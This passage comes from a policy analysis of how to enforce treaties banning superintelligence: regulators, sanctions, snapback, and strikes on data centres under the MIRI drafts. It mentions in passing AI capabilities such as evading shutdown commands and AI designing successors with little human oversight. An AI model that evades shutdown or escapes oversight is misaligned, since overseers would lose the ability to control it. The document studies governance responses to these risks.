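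A law creating an independent agency would help, but the agency might not stay independent. In 2025 President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the statute allowed removal only for specific causes such as neglect of duty. Funding could also be a problem. ControlAI's proposal for the United States suggests funding the regulator, like the Food and Drug Administration, with fees from the companies it oversees. But while a drug regulator can approve some products and reject others, an AI regulator that stopped frontier training altogether would put much of its income at risk.

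American companies can also challenge the government in court, a check that Chinese companies mostly lack. Courts could stop a president from using the treaty to punish one company and benefit another, but they could also block the treaty's own restrictions. The ban on dangerous research is the most vulnerable to challenge, because under the First Amendment courts presume that orders preventing publication are unconstitutional. The government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. In 1979, it persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, then dropped the case after other publications printed similar information. A treaty cannot override the Constitution, so the United States might promise a research ban in good faith and then be unable to enforce all of it.

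### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A bill now before Congress shows what much harsher national penalties might look like. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled it in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026).

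According to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Sanders's office, the new agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle. It would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as evading shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies that violated the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution, and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors compare these sentences to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The penalties also cover attempts to violate or circumvent the rules, so prosecutors would not have to wait until a superintelligence had been built, which would be too late.

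The bill would make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban on superintelligence, but the terms of any agreement, including inspections, would depend on negotiations with other countries. A British bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel would also oblige the government to seek an international agreement, and would create criminal offences punishable by large fines or imprisonment. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that bills without government sponsorship, like Sobel's, very rarely become law.

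Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits that the American bill would ban. If so, prosecutors would also have to choose whom to charge. That discretion would allow the selective enforcement that the critic of *A Narrow Path* describes in China. A limit in FLOP would leave less room for selective enforcement, because a training run either exceeds the number or does not. In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. That ban would cover fewer systems, but prosecutors would still need to define how much help from AI counts as building.

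### Telling a weak government from a protective one

A government that secretly backed a forbidden project could blame a rogue company. Under general international law, a state is not automatically responsible for what private companies do, but it is responsible if it directed the company or failed in its own duty to prevent the violation. Other states may struggle to prove either. The table compares how the proposed measures would work in each situation.

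| Measure | If the government cannot control its companies | If the government shields them |
|---|---|---|
| National licences and criminal penalties | Supply legal powers that it may lack | Little effect, because it can decline to use them |
| Equipment and training for regulators | Help local officials find violations | Let foreign staff observe some of the regulators' work |
| Foreign inspectors and auditors | Find what companies hide from regulators | Expose violations at the sites they can enter |
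| Asylum for informants | Protects employees from their company | Protects them from their government once they are abroad |
| International certification of national regulators | Shows where a country needs help | Gives other states grounds to act |

Robert Trager and others proposed a certification scheme, which Scholefield and colleagues describe. An international organisation would check whether each state met common standards, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. The International Civil Aviation Organization already audits national aviation regulators in a similar way. Such audits would detect missing laws and untrained staff more easily than they would detect a secret instruction to ignore one company.

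A short deadline would make it harder for a government to pretend that it cannot control a company. Once another state had identified a forbidden training run, the host government might have 48 hours to cut the power or ask for foreign help. A government that had lost control of the company would have good reason to accept help, while one protecting the company would probably refuse. If it refused, the treaty could treat the project as the government's own. None of the drafts contains this rule, but it would suit China and the United States, the two countries that matter most. After the Ant and Anthropic cases, neither government could easily claim that it was unable to stop a known project at one of its own companies.

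## What penalties short of force would a state face?

If a government continues a forbidden project after other states have exposed it, those states have to inflict a serious loss on it. This loss is L in the deterrence test. Most of the published texts name no penalty for states. The MIRI drafts do, but they leave its size and timing to later decisions.

### What the MIRI drafts provide

Short of force, the council in either MIRI draft can respond to a breach with extra monitoring, the surrender of chips or a call for sanctions. Under Article XI, the council "can" act, so it could also find a breach and do nothing. The article doesn't match penalties to offences, so a government that submitted its chip register late would face the same possible penalties as one that ran a secret training project.

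Article XII also lets parties act without a ruling. Any party with credible evidence of a project aimed at superintelligence may impose trade restrictions, asset restrictions or visa bans, or appeal to the UN Security Council. Except in emergencies, Scher and colleagues want parties to take these steps before any use of force.

The September draft on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website contains another penalty in its article on chip production. The international agency must authorise every sale of chip-making equipment, even between members, and must weigh the risk that the buyer will divert the equipment or leave the treaty. A state caught cheating would probably fail that assessment. Other members could then not lawfully supply it with new equipment, and this would not require a council vote.

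| Penalty in the MIRI drafts | Who decides | Does it bind other parties? | Who pays, besides the violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra monitoring | Council | No | Whoever supplies the inspectors |
| Surrender of chips | Council | No | Nobody |
| Call for sanctions | Council | No | States that choose to impose them |
| Trade, asset and visa measures | Each state | No | States that choose to impose them |
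| Refusal of chip-making equipment (September draft) | Agency | Yes | Equipment makers |
| UN sanctions | Security Council, subject to veto | Yes | The violator's trading partners |

No penalty in the table is automatic. The first two, extra monitoring and the surrender of chips, do little to raise L. Extra monitoring makes the next violation easier to detect. Surrendering chips removes the means of finishing the current violation, but at the 2025 price 10,000 H100s cost about $310 million, which a large state could easily afford to lose. Only sanctions could inflict a loss comparable to what a government might hope to gain from superintelligence, and neither draft obliges anyone to impose them.

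Under Article XII, parties promise not to retaliate against a state that takes a Protective Action, such as seizing chips or bombing a data centre. Oddly, the promise does not cover trade and asset restrictions, which are not Protective Actions because states are supposed to try them first. A violator could therefore retaliate against a tariff without breaking the treaty, but not against an air strike that met the article's conditions. Extending the promise to sanctions would remove a reason for states to skip them and go straight to a Protective Action.

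### Texts that name no penalty

Miotti's 2023 compute cap draft refers dangerous projects to the Security Council, which can order sanctions that bind every UN member. But the Council could do that without the treaty.

Scholefield and colleagues specify no penalty for a state that ignores a pause under the Conditional Treaty, and they discuss trade mainly as a reason to join. But they cite research by Steven Hoffman and others, who found better results from treaties that deal with trade or finance and include some means of enforcement. That finding supports writing trade penalties into the treaty. The certification scheme they describe could provide such a penalty, because a state that lost its certificate would also lose access to certified states' markets for AI products.

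The executive summary of *A Narrow Path* sets out no penalties for states. The CIGI convention's adjudicator could recommend penalties, but the text lists none.

A separate plan, written for middle powers (countries that cannot compete with the United States or China in AI), sets out its escalating penalties more clearly. As eva b described it on the forum LessWrong, members would first tighten export controls on a violator, then impose targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes and finally full economic isolation. The plan would apply these penalties even to a superpower. They are the heaviest in any of these texts, and would also do the most harm to the states imposing them.

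### The second collaboration problem

Sanctions hurt both sides, because a country that stops trading with a violator loses customers or suppliers. All the other states benefit if the violator backs down, whether or not they imposed sanctions. Each would therefore prefer that others impose them.

Sanctions can create a second collaboration problem, with the same structure as the one the treaty was meant to solve. Suppose ten governments can each join a sanctions campaign. Each government that joins loses 3, but the added pressure on the violator is worth 1 to each of the ten. If all ten join, each gains 10 and loses 3, for a net gain of 7. A government that stays out while the other nine join gains 9 and loses nothing. Whatever the others do, a government that joins loses 3 and gains only 1 from its own participation, so none joins and all end up with zero.

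Sanctions also cost some participating countries more than others. China accounted for more than a third of the 2024 sales of ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, so a ban on sales to China would cost the Netherlands far more than, say, Portugal. Some countries can profit from staying out. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, India raised Russia's share of its crude oil imports from about 2 per cent to more than a third, buying it at a discount because Western buyers had left.

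The problem is smaller when one state has an unusually large stake. If American sanctions on a Chinese violation were worth 4 to the United States even without other countries' sanctions, it would impose them whatever anyone else did. But sanctions by a single country are less effective because the target can trade with others. Governments that shared the drafters' fear of extinction would value stopping the violator much more, but a small country could still reason that its own embargo would not change the outcome.

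A treaty could oblige all parties to impose a stated penalty once a breach is found, and use a common fund to compensate the countries hurt most by imposing it. Under Article 50 of the UN Charter, a country that suffers special economic problems because of UN sanctions has a right to consult the Security Council about them but no right to compensation. Neither MIRI draft has a compensation fund, but the September draft already requires contributions on a scale derived from the UN's, and these could pay for one.

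Members could also punish states that refuse to take part. Starting in 2012, the United States threatened to cut foreign banks off from the American financial system if their countries did not buy less Iranian oil. Iran's crude exports fell by about half within two years. Few other governments could make such a threat. Under the middle-powers plan, a superpower could offer members good deals, one at a time, to leave the coalition. A heavy penalty for leaving would discourage members from accepting, but imposing it would also harm the remaining members.

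### How often do sanctions work?

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott, Elliott and Oegg, third edition, 2007) is the best-known count of how often sanctions succeed, covering 204 episodes since the First World War. Each episode received two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the target gave way and one for how much the sanctions contributed. An episode counted as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more, which requires at least a 3 on both. By that standard, sanctions succeeded in 34 per cent of the episodes.

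The success rate of sanctions depends heavily on the demand. Sanctions succeeded in 51 per cent of cases when the aim was a modest policy change, 31 per cent when it was to weaken the target's military power, and 21 per cent when it was to stop a military adventure. A demand that a government give up a secret AI project it considers vital to its security would be among the harder ones.

Robert Pape, a political scientist, argued in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) that even these rates were far too high. He re-examined the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition and accepted only five, about 4 per cent of all the cases. Of the other 35, he concluded that force had decided the outcome in 18, the target had not made the concession in eight, six were trade disputes or otherwise outside his definition, and three were unclear. Elliott replied that sanctions usually accompany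 other pressure, and that the sensible question is whether they helped.

The two counts measure different things. The higher one is closer to what the MIRI drafts propose, because they combine sanctions with a threat of force. Pape's count, which is discouragingly low, is more relevant to penalties that have to work without force behind them.

However, both counts mostly cover states that had already defied a threat. A government that gave up a plan because it feared sanctions may never appear in the data. Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) found that after the United States committed itself to sanctioning proliferators in the late 1970s, countries that depended on it became less likely to start nuclear weapons programmes. Sanctions imposed on programmes already under way mostly failed, because those governments depended less on the United States or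 had misjudged the risk. Sanctions under an AI treaty could follow a similar pattern, deterring many smaller states but having much less effect on the United States and China.

A rough calculation shows why the largest states are hard to deter. Suppose sanctions cost a country 3 per cent of its annual output for ten years, or 30 per cent of one year's output in total, and its government expects the forbidden AI to raise growth by 2 percentage points a year. Ignoring compounding, output would be 2 per cent higher in the first year, 4 per cent in the second and 20 per cent in the tenth, and the gains would add up to 110 per cent of one year's output. If other states detect four in five violations and punish nine-tenths of those they detect, the loss needed to deter the country is about 0.39 times the gain, or 43 per cent of a year's output. If they punish only half of those they detect, it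 rises to 165 per cent. The 30 per cent loss from sanctions is too small in both cases, even without counting any military advantage from the AI.

Sanctions are also slow. The Security Council first imposed them on Iran's nuclear programme in 2006, when Iran had a few hundred uranium-enrichment centrifuges. By the time Iran accepted limits in 2015, it had about 19,000. The sanctions probably helped to produce the deal, but that took nine years. A large hidden cluster could finish a dangerous training run in a month. Penalties imposed after such a run begins cannot realistically stop it, so they are useful mainly as a deterrent.

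### Suspending a member's rights

Governments find it easier to agree on a penalty that requires no sacrifice from them. In April 2021, the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended some of Syria's rights, the first time they had done this to any state. Syria lost its vote in the conference of members and the Executive Council, and could not stand for the council or hold office. It still had to meet all its obligations, including admitting inspectors.

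The vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions. Suspension needed two-thirds of the yes and no votes, and 85 per cent were in favour. No single government had a veto, so Russia, which opposed the suspension and had repeatedly blocked action on Syria in the Security Council, could not stop it.

The process took four years. Investigators concluded in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities involved, and Syria did not comply. After the suspension, Bashar al-Assad's government still did not fully account for its stockpile. Serious cooperation began only after rebels overthrew him in December 2024.

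The vote in The Hague to suspend a government willing to use nerve gas was unlikely to change that government's conduct, but it recorded a collective judgement that other governments could cite when imposing their own sanctions. Suspension may matter more to states that value their standing. In an AI treaty, its main use would be to stop a violator from obstructing its own case. Article XI in the MIRI drafts does not list suspension among the council's options. Under the September draft, a great power found in breach would keep its seat and could vote on its own punishment. Under the November draft, suspending either superpower would require that superpower's consent and would leave the other in sole control of the council.

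### Snapback

The negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal faced a version of the veto problem. The deal lifted UN sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. If Iran cheated, Western governments expected Russia or China to veto any attempt to restore them. The negotiators therefore reversed the question put to the Security Council, in a procedure known as "snapback":

1. A participant in the deal notifies the Security Council of what it considers significant non-performance.
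2. The council has 30 days to adopt a resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted.
3. Any permanent member can veto that resolution.
4. If the council adopts nothing, the old sanctions return in full.

Ordinarily, new sanctions need nine of the council's 15 votes and no veto, so a single veto can protect the accused state. Under snapback, earlier sanctions return unless the council votes to keep them lifted, so an accuser with a veto can bring them back by blocking that vote.

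On 28 August 2025, Britain, France and Germany started the procedure for restoring UN sanctions on Iran. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got only four votes, with nine against and two abstentions, so it failed without a veto. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same margin a week later, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September. As the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2026) noted, this restored all the UN sanctions that the 2015 nuclear deal had lifted, even though the deal was not legally binding. The Security Council resolution that endorsed the deal provided the binding force.

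Snapback worked as intended, but it is an imperfect model for two reasons. First, Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits since 2019, yet the Europeans did not trigger the mechanism until less than two months before it was due to expire. A rule can make a penalty automatic once a government asks for it, but governments may still be reluctant to ask. Second, Russia and China called the restored sanctions invalid and refused to recognise them, and China was by far the largest buyer of Iranian oil. The sanctions were binding, but their effect still depended on whether the states with the most trade to lose would apply them.

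The third limitation is that a penalty can reduce the chance of detecting the next violation, which is a serious drawback in a treaty that relies on inspectors. The EU Consortium reported that snapback prompted Iran to renew its threats to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 9 September, during the 30 days, Iran had reached a new understanding with the IAEA on inspections, but it declared it void in November.

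### Could snapback work between the United States and China?

Under the November MIRI draft, the council can order a penalty only with the consent of both the United States and China. A snapback clause could impose a stated penalty on the accused state a few days after an accusation, unless both countries agreed to lift it. If China presented evidence of a secret American data centre, for example, the United States could not block the penalty by withholding its vote.

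But the clause would work just as well if the accusation were false. Iran had no veto and could not start the procedure against anyone else. The United States and China would each be able to start it against the other, and each would have a commercial reason to hold back the other's AI industry. The Iran deal had a milder version of this problem in 2020, when the United States tried to trigger snapback two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the Security Council's 15 members rejected the attempt, and the UN did not restore the sanctions. A council of two would have no such majority to judge whether an accusation was in good faith.

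The size of the penalty would be another difficulty, because a snapback clause that promised a full embargo would not be very credible. Europe had little to lose in Iran, where its trade in goods was worth under €5 billion a year. American trade in goods with China was worth about $580 billion in 2024. In April 2025, the two countries raised tariffs on each other to 145 and 125 per cent, and within about five weeks they had agreed to cut most of the increase. Each can clearly hurt the other, but neither was willing to bear the losses for long.

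A smaller penalty aimed at AI would be more credible. The November draft already requires inspectors from both countries to approve any training run above 10²² FLOP, so either country can refuse new approvals with almost no harm to itself. This resembles a snapback, since permission lapses unless both countries renew it. Refusal would hurt a company that wanted to train lawfully, but it would do little to a government running a forbidden project on undeclared chips.

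Extending the same rule to the running of existing models would be a much harsher penalty. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for a system that could pause AI development, suggests revoking chips' operating licences or having chips deactivate themselves when they exceed a cap on computation. If every large data centre needed a licence that both powers renewed every 90 days, a refusal would shut down much of the accused country's AI industry. Other states would not need to join an embargo, which would mostly remove the problem of who bears its cost. The penalty could also take effect in time to matter if licences could be suspended within days, but a 30-day wait like the one in the Iran case would be too long.

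Neither government is likely to let its rival shut down the AI systems in its hospitals and banks, and chips secure enough to enforce such licences against a determined state are still years away. Hidden chips made without the mechanism would keep running. A more acceptable version might cover only the largest data centres, exempt essential services, and restore the licences automatically if the accuser failed to name a site within five days or if inspectors found nothing there. The accused state could then end the penalty quickly by opening the site, but the penalty would continue for as long as it refused.

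## When do the drafts allow force, and would that deter or provoke?

Sanctions work too slowly to stop a training run that could finish in a month, so the MIRI drafts also authorise Protective Actions. Under Article XII, a state that found a forbidden project could hack it, seize its chips or bomb the building. The article's wording is almost identical in the September 2025 draft from *If Anyone Builds It* and the November draft by Scher and colleagues.

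### What Article XII permits

A state may act when it has credible evidence that someone is working towards superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or intends to do so imminently. The target can be a party, a non-party (including a state that has left) or a private group. The article doesn't define credible evidence, and the state need not show its evidence to anyone beforehand.

The first condition for an air strike is easier to meet than it looks, because the drafts presume that any unauthorised project above the training limits aims to build superintelligence. On a literal reading, even a small group that used 16 chips to exceed the post-training limit would meet it.

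The action must also be necessary and proportionate, which should rule out bombing if the local police could unplug the chips. Force is a last resort after sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". That exception could cover most serious cases, because a large cluster can finish a training run quickly.

Article XII lists cyber operations, the seizure of chip clusters, military attacks on AI hardware and the disabling of facilities that directly support the work. These are only examples, and they don't include attacks on people. A government could still argue that the treaty allows it to kill AI researchers, much as Israel killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists in its June 2025 attack on Iran. States must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The existing law of war is stricter,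 because it forbids any attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with its military advantage, whatever the mission requires.

When the operation begins, or as soon as security permits, the acting state must publish a statement in which it explains the protective purpose, identifies the activities and equipment under attack, and specifies what would end the operation. The state may not use the operation to take territory, change a government or pursue wider military aims. It must stop when the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ceased, when the target verifiably surrenders or loses its chips, or when the acting state decides the threat has passed.

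Other parties promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation, and not to retaliate. The promise would also bind a target that had joined the treaty. But it covers only actions that meet the article's conditions, and a government whose data centre had just been blown up would almost certainly say that the attack did not meet them.

### One state can decide alone

Under both drafts, any party may take a Protective Action on its own judgement, without the Executive Council's prior approval. The council reviews the action afterwards. If it finds that the action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can respond as it would to any other violation, for example by calling for sanctions.

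The September draft makes this review meaningful, at least on paper. A majority of the 15 members could rule against the United States for bombing the wrong building, and the council must report its review to the conference of all parties. Under the November draft, the same ruling would need the consent of the United States. Either superpower on the council can also veto the technical body's decisions. These probably include certifying that the dangerous work has stopped, which is one of the events that would oblige that superpower to stop using force.

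Requiring the November council to approve each action in advance would let the United States and China each veto action against their own secret projects. The possibility of unilateral action is the main reason that *q*, the chance that punishment follows detection, stays above zero for those two countries. This objection to prior approval is much weaker for third countries. The draft could require both powers to consent to an attack on any other country, which would also make it less likely that one of them would retaliate on the target's behalf.

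### The case for writing it down

Most arms control treaties don't mention that members might bomb a violator. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement could also leave this out. They include it because they consider the threat of force central to the agreement and think a potential violator is easier to deter if it knows what to expect. Written terms also let the drafters limit the use of force, as they do by banning annexation.

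Governments that came to fear superintelligence might attack a rival's project with or without a treaty. MIRI therefore presents the agreement as a way to avoid war, since a frightened government could try inspections and a dispute procedure first. This is the best argument for Article XII, but its strength depends on whether the article makes governments use those alternatives, and the text doesn't require an inspection before an attack.

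MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to a defensive military alliance between rivals, such as Athens and Sparta against Persia, or the Western Allies and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. The comparison helps explain why Washington and Beijing might cooperate despite their distrust. It works less well for enforcement, because the wartime Allies all knew who the enemy was. Under this agreement, the enemy might be one of the members, and some members might not believe that the danger exists.

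The essay also argues that deterrence cannot stop superintelligence because some powerful actors want the prize too much, so the coalition must defeat their projects. This is hard to reconcile with the notes to Article XII, which call the threat of force a "deterrence regime". Deterrence requires a threat that the violator believes, whereas defeating projects requires attacks that succeed every time.

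A rough calculation shows how hard the second aim is. If other states detected 80 per cent of secret projects, attacked 90 per cent of those, and stopped the project in 90 per cent of attacks, they would stop about 65 per cent of all secret projects (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9). A government that made three independent attempts would then have about a 73 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The drafters consider one success a catastrophe, so the threat has to discourage most governments from trying.

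### Would such an attack be lawful?

The UN Charter forbids force between states, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise it, and under Article 51 a state may defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments also accept force against an attack that is about to happen. ARROWS, a law firm, distinguishes this pre-emptive force from preventive force, which targets a threat that may appear later and has no valid basis in the Charter.

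Article XII cites Article 51 of the UN Charter and calls its own measures pre-emptive. Measures usually count as pre-emptive only if an attack is imminent, but Article XII requires only that work on superintelligence be imminent. A training run harms nobody while it is under way, and the resulting model might turn out to be harmless. Most Protective Actions would therefore be preventive by the usual test.

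The drafters reply that the threat is so large and fast-moving that it would be too late for states to defend themselves if they waited. Israel made a similar argument in 1981 after bombing Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor, which had not yet started operating. The UN Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn the attack.

Cyber sabotage is easier to defend legally. According to the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, the vast majority of cyber operations probably fall below the threshold for a use of force, so a state would not need to claim self-defence, though other rules of international law would still apply. The institute notes that many people regard Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, as a use of force, but no state has formally said so.

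A party to the treaty would have accepted Article XII in advance, and a state's consent can make a foreign military operation on its territory lawful. It is much less clear whether consent given years earlier would still count if the government objected at the time of the attack. The UN Charter also takes priority over other treaties, and some rules are peremptory, meaning states cannot set them aside by agreement. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* includes the protection of a state's political independence among these peremptory rules.

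The African Union's founding treaty is a partial precedent. It gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity, but the assembly of member states must make the decision, and no member may act alone. A similar rule would make an AI treaty easier to defend in law, though a vote would take time and a superpower could ignore the result.

### False alarms and pretexts

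Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if forbidden projects were rare. Suppose that one in 20 suspected sites hosts such a project, and that an intelligence agency judges both kinds of site correctly 90 per cent of the time. Among 1,000 suspected sites, it would identify 45 of the 50 that host forbidden projects and wrongly flag 95 of the other 950. About two-thirds of the sites on its target list would therefore have no forbidden project. A second, independent and equally accurate check would cut that share to about one in five.

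The United States made a mistake of this kind in 1998, when it destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, partly because a soil sample seemed to contain an ingredient of nerve gas. No convincing evidence ever emerged that the factory made weapons.

An inspection is the obvious second check. Article I commits parties to the dispute procedure in order to reduce unnecessary Protective Actions, but Article XII does not require them to use it before resorting to force. The drafts could require the acting state to demand entry first and allow an attack only if the target refused for 24 hours, so that an innocent government could protect itself by admitting inspectors. The delay would give a guilty government one more day, in which 10,000 H100s would complete less than 1 per cent of a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

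A government could also invoke the treaty dishonestly. The 1960 Treaty of Guarantee for Cyprus let Britain, Greece or Turkey take action alone if they could not agree on joint action, but only to restore the island's constitutional order. Turkey relied on that clause when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by Greece's military government. Lawyers still dispute whether "action" included force, and Turkish troops remain in northern Cyprus. Article XII is better drafted, because it explicitly bans annexation and requires a public explanation. But it gives the same power to every party, including rivals such as India and Pakistan that have other reasons to attack each other.

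Fear of pretexts for attack could also weaken inspections. The chip register gives the location of every large cluster, so it would also serve as a list of targets. A government that distrusted its neighbours might leave some of its chips off the register even if it had no forbidden project.

### A target with nuclear weapons

The United States and China, the two countries most able to build superintelligence, both have nuclear weapons. An attack by either on a data centre in the other could start a war that killed hundreds of millions of people. Whether a government would accept that risk depends on how dangerous it thinks AI is.

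Suppose an attack has a 90 per cent chance of stopping the project and a 5 per cent chance of causing nuclear war, and that two governments consider nuclear war and an AI catastrophe equally bad. A government that puts the risk from the project at 15 per cent would attack, because that removes 13.5 percentage points of risk and adds 5. If the other government puts the risk at 2 per cent, it would expect an attack to remove only 1.8 points, so it would not attack. It would see no reason for the first government's attack except aggression, and would be more likely to respond with force.

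Past behaviour suggests that great powers are cautious about using force against each other. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 but decided against it, even though China had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. A threat to bomb a nuclear power's data centres is therefore less credible than the text of Article XII implies, though a threat to sabotage them covertly is more credible.

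### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some strategists think that states would threaten one another's AI projects even without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this idea in 2025 and named it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) summarises the argument that any superpower would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project to stop the rival from turning a lead in AI into lasting dominance, and that the rival would then hold back.

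*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes possible measures of increasing severity, from cyberattacks and corrupting models to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. The threat of these measures alone might make states restrain themselves. This deterrence is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and can stop it.

MAIM and Article XII rely on similar threats but differ in what surrounds them.

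| | MAIM | Article XII of the MIRI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| What states fear | A rival's dominance, or loss of control | Mainly loss of control |
| What triggers an attack | Any project a state finds threatening | Credible evidence of a breach of the treaty |
| Source of information | Mostly spying | Spying, inspections and a chip register |
| Promise not to retaliate | None | From all parties, if the conditions are met |
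| Later review | None | By the Executive Council |

Most criticism of MAIM concerns visibility and timing. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that the scheme assumes there is a level of AI progress that rivals can monitor and at which an attack would still prevent smarter AI. *Against racing to AGI* adds that better security could make projects resistant to hacking and covert sabotage. States could then threaten each other only with missiles, which would make deterrence dangerously unstable. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford doubts the comparison with nuclear deterrence.

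Critics, including David Abecassis, who later co-wrote the November MIRI draft, also question whether governments would have the foresight to act in time. Hendrycks and Khoja reply in AI Frontiers that national security establishments will be aware of the stakes. They expect that an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors with little human oversight, would especially alarm governments, because even the developer's allies would fear that nobody could control the result.

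A treaty would answer some of these criticisms. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP gives states an agreed line far below the current frontier, and the register shows where to look. A treaty would help less with AI research by existing models. Article XII would leave states with much the same problem there as MAIM, because they would have to guess from outside which projects had become dangerous.

### What bombing has done to weapons programmes

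Scher and colleagues cite attacks on the Iraqi and Iranian weapons programmes as precedents for Article XII. The table adds Israel's attacks on Osirak and a Syrian reactor, and shows what happened to inspections after each operation.

| Operation | What it destroyed | What happened to inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Israel against Iraq, 1981 | The Osirak reactor | Continued at declared sites, but missed a new secret programme |
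| United States and Britain against Iraq, 1998 | Military and suspected weapons sites | Inspectors left before the bombing and returned only in 2002 |
| Israel against Syria, 2007 | A nearly finished reactor | Syria allowed one visit to the site |
| Stuxnet against Iran, around 2010 | About 1,000 centrifuges | Continued |
| Israel and the United States against Iran, June 2025 | Enrichment and conversion plants | Iran shut inspectors out of the bombed sites |

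Force can work, as when Israel destroyed Syria's reactor and Syria never rebuilt it. That may be partly because Israel said nothing in public for over a decade, which let the Syrian government deny any loss. Article XII's public statement would remove that option. But Iraq responded to the loss of Osirak with a much larger secret effort to enrich uranium, which inspectors discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Of the three attacks, Stuxnet did the least harm to inspections, though Iran replaced the broken centrifuges within about a year.

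The June 2025 attacks on Iran are the most relevant because Iran was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty with inspectors on its territory. Israel began bombing on 13 June, and the United States joined nine days later. The attacks destroyed the above-ground enrichment plant at Natanz and badly damaged the underground halls there and the uranium facilities at Isfahan. The United States also dropped its largest conventional bombs on the enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's programme at a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Aaron Scher cited the attacks that August in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* but said that their effect was not yet known.

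The effect on inspections was clearer. Before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. On 2 July, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, and the remaining inspectors left two days later. Some returned in August, and by November they had visited undamaged sites about a dozen times, but not Fordow, Natanz or Isfahan. The attacks had destroyed much of the equipment that inspectors had monitored, and had left them unable to say where the enriched uranium was.

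An attack on an AI project could have a similar result. Bombs would destroy chips, but a partly trained model is a file that can be copied and stored elsewhere. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up about 2 terabytes and fits on a portable drive. If the state had a copy and other chips, it could resume training from the last saved point, probably after expelling the inspectors. An attack is therefore most useful early in a run, when the evidence is also weakest.

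The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, eight months after the first attacks, which had not settled the dispute. The Center for International Policy argues that earlier American governments at least tried to present their uses of force as lawful, while the current one no longer does. The conditions in Article XII would do little to restrain a government that doesn't care about legal justification, though other governments could still cite them against it.

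The second war also brought attacks on data centres. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) describes Iranian strikes on Amazon facilities in the Gulf, amid claims that commercial cloud services may have been supporting AI-assisted military targeting. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) found it unclear how much damage was done in the United Arab Emirates, but some banks reported outages and Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions. An international lawyer told The Intercept (2026) that, under the dominant legal view, an entire building can become a lawful target if it contributes to military action, even if civilians also use it.

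Protective Actions would raise the same problem, because the drafts gather AI chips into a few large facilities. The September draft asks states to avoid keeping AI chips in the same buildings as other computers, which would spare some banks and websites but not a hospital that depended on an AI model running in the bombed building. Cutting the site's power would cause the same outage, but the hospital could recover faster than if the chips were destroyed.

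### Texts that do not authorise force

The other main proposals avoid these dangers by not providing for force. Neither the Conditional Treaty provisions recommended by Scholefield and colleagues nor the executive summary of *A Narrow Path* contains an equivalent of Article XII. Governments would find such texts easier to sign. But if a member continued a forbidden project despite sanctions, the others would have to choose between accepting the project and attacking without agreed limits.

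The emergency plans in Miotti's 2023 compute cap draft concern each state's ability to halt training runs, or cut off access to a dangerous model, on its own territory. The draft would leave force against another state to the Security Council's existing powers, subject to the veto.

Miotti's draft also includes an international hotline between national leaders, a safeguard that Article XII lacks. Under the MIRI drafts, a government could receive no warning before a Protective Action. A call beforehand would give a government that was violating the treaty time to copy its model. But it would also give a compliant government a chance to invite inspectors, and a nuclear-armed one some assurance that the incoming aircraft were targeting a data centre, not its missiles.

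## What happens when a state withdraws or never joins?

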